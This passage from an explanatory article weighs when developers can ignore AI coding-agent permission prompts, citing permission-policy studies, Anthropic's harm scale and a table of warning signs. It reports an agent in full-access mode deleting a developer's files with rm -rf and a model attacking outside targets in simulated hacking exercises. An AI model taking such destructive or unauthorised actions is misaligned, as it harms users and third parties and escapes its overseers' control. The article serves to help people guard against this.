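An agent run without isolation can do serious damage even if it has no production credentials. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a developer named Shumer whose agent ran `rm -rf`, which deletes files permanently. He acknowledged using full-access mode, in which the agent runs directly on the user's computer. OpenAI's president later contacted him and offered help that few other developers could expect.

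Standing rules also take effort mainly once, when people write them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote four rules in advance spent 129 seconds on the rules and their decisions over the simulated day, compared with 142 seconds for people who answered every prompt. The difference could be due to chance, but the saving should grow as the rules cover more days. A rule about a kind of action, such as "never delete", is only as reliable as the software that decides which tools it covers. In a separate test with descriptions of real tools, a model that made this decision failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, which is still far better than Anthropic's testers did with prompts.

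Adding a sentence to the instructions takes even less effort. For OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. Even the lower rate is far too high for a live database, so the sentence supplements isolation but can't replace it.

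Some work needs the credentials, such as moving a live database to a new structure, and for that work the developer has to read a few of the prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. That share is approximate, because it relies on Claude's judgment and only about half of the actions were software work. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 consequential actions a day would take less than one irreversible action a day. If all the harm assumed above came from irreversible actions, one in 800 of them would be harmful, and spending a minute reading each one would save over half an hour on average.

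### Signs to look for

A developer can't calculate p × d × H × s for every prompt, but can mostly decide whether to ignore a warning from a few facts about the situation. Anthropic's scale for grading harm starts at zero, for actions that the user can fully reverse and that affect only the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting records from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

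Two of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed also treat effects on other people as a reason to step in. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses the automatic check for all his coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before they go out. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, set the check not to approve messages or emails to other people. A badly worded message does much less damage than a deleted database, but the sender can't take it back and somebody else has to deal with it.

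Ignoring a warning is sensible when every answer falls in the middle column. Any answer in the right-hand column is a reason to stop and read the warning or, better, to change the setup so that the question doesn't come up again.

| Question | Neglect is probably sensible | Neglect is probably a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer undo it? | Yes, from version history or by rebuilding the environment | No, or only with days of work |
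| Is the agent isolated? | Yes, it can reach only a copy of the project | No, it can reach the whole computer or a live system |
| Are there secrets within reach? | None | Passwords, keys or customers' data |
| Does anyone else depend on the result? | Nobody yet | Colleagues, customers or other projects |
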